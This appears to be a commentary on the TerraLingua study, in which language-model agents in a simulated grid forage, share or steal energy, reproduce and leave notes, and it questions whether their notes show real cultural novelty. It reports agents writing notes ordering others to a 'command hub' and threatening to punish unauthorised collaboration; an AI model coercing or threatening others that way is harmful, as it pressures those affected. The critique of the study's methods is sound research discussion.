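*TerraLingua* puts language-model agents in a simulated grid with food in some cells. Each agent sees only its surroundings and has a limited lifespan. It uses up energy, eats to regain it, and can give energy to other agents or steal it from them. With enough energy, it can produce offspring, which inherit its personality traits with small changes. Agents also write notes, called artifacts, which can outlast their writers and which other agents can read, revise or destroy.

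The agents divided up work, made rules for cooperating and tried to govern one another. In one run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", then notes declaring independence, and then one threatening to punish unauthorised collaboration. In a different series, notes about first meetings led to proposals for sharing energy, then to a formal sharing protocol and a master plan that used maps of food. Such branching series are consistent with cumulative culture, according to the study.

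Some of this information was new, because no book or website records where food lay in that particular grid. An agent's note about it had to come from experience. In one run, agents found their way and gathered food using path markers that another agent had left. As in human culture, they benefited from knowledge they had not acquired themselves.

The manifestos are much weaker evidence of novelty. Language models are trained on many declarations of independence, management plans and stories about rebels. An agent given an order in its prompt can produce a declaration of freedom by continuing a familiar story, even if it has learned nothing from the conflict. Recombining old ideas can still be creative, as people showed when they used cord for nets and bows. But people can test an improvement to a net by measuring the catch, and they can't test the wording of a manifesto in a similar way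 unless it changes how well the agents live.

The researchers also used a language model, the "AI Anthropologist", to label behaviour and infer which notes descended from which. This lets them analyse far more text than people could read. But a model that learned from the same kinds of text as the agents may label behaviour as politics or progress just because the agents use words associated with them. Its errors may correlate with theirs, so its labels are weaker evidence that something interesting has happened than an independent judge's would be.

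The personality traits make agents differ in a controlled way and can shift over generations. They probably affect how an agent approaches a situation more than what it knows, because describing a trait in a prompt does not change the model's weights. Cautious and bold copies of one model could therefore still share the same misconceptions.

A few experiments could help distinguish what agents learn from new experience from what they recombine from their training text. Researchers could delete all the notes halfway through a run and see whether later generations survive less well. They could also change the rules of the world so that familiar advice fails, for instance by making food spoil faster when agents store it together. If agents gradually began to recommend keeping food apart in their notes, and newcomers who read those notes did better, the agents would have learned something from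 their world that was not in their training text.
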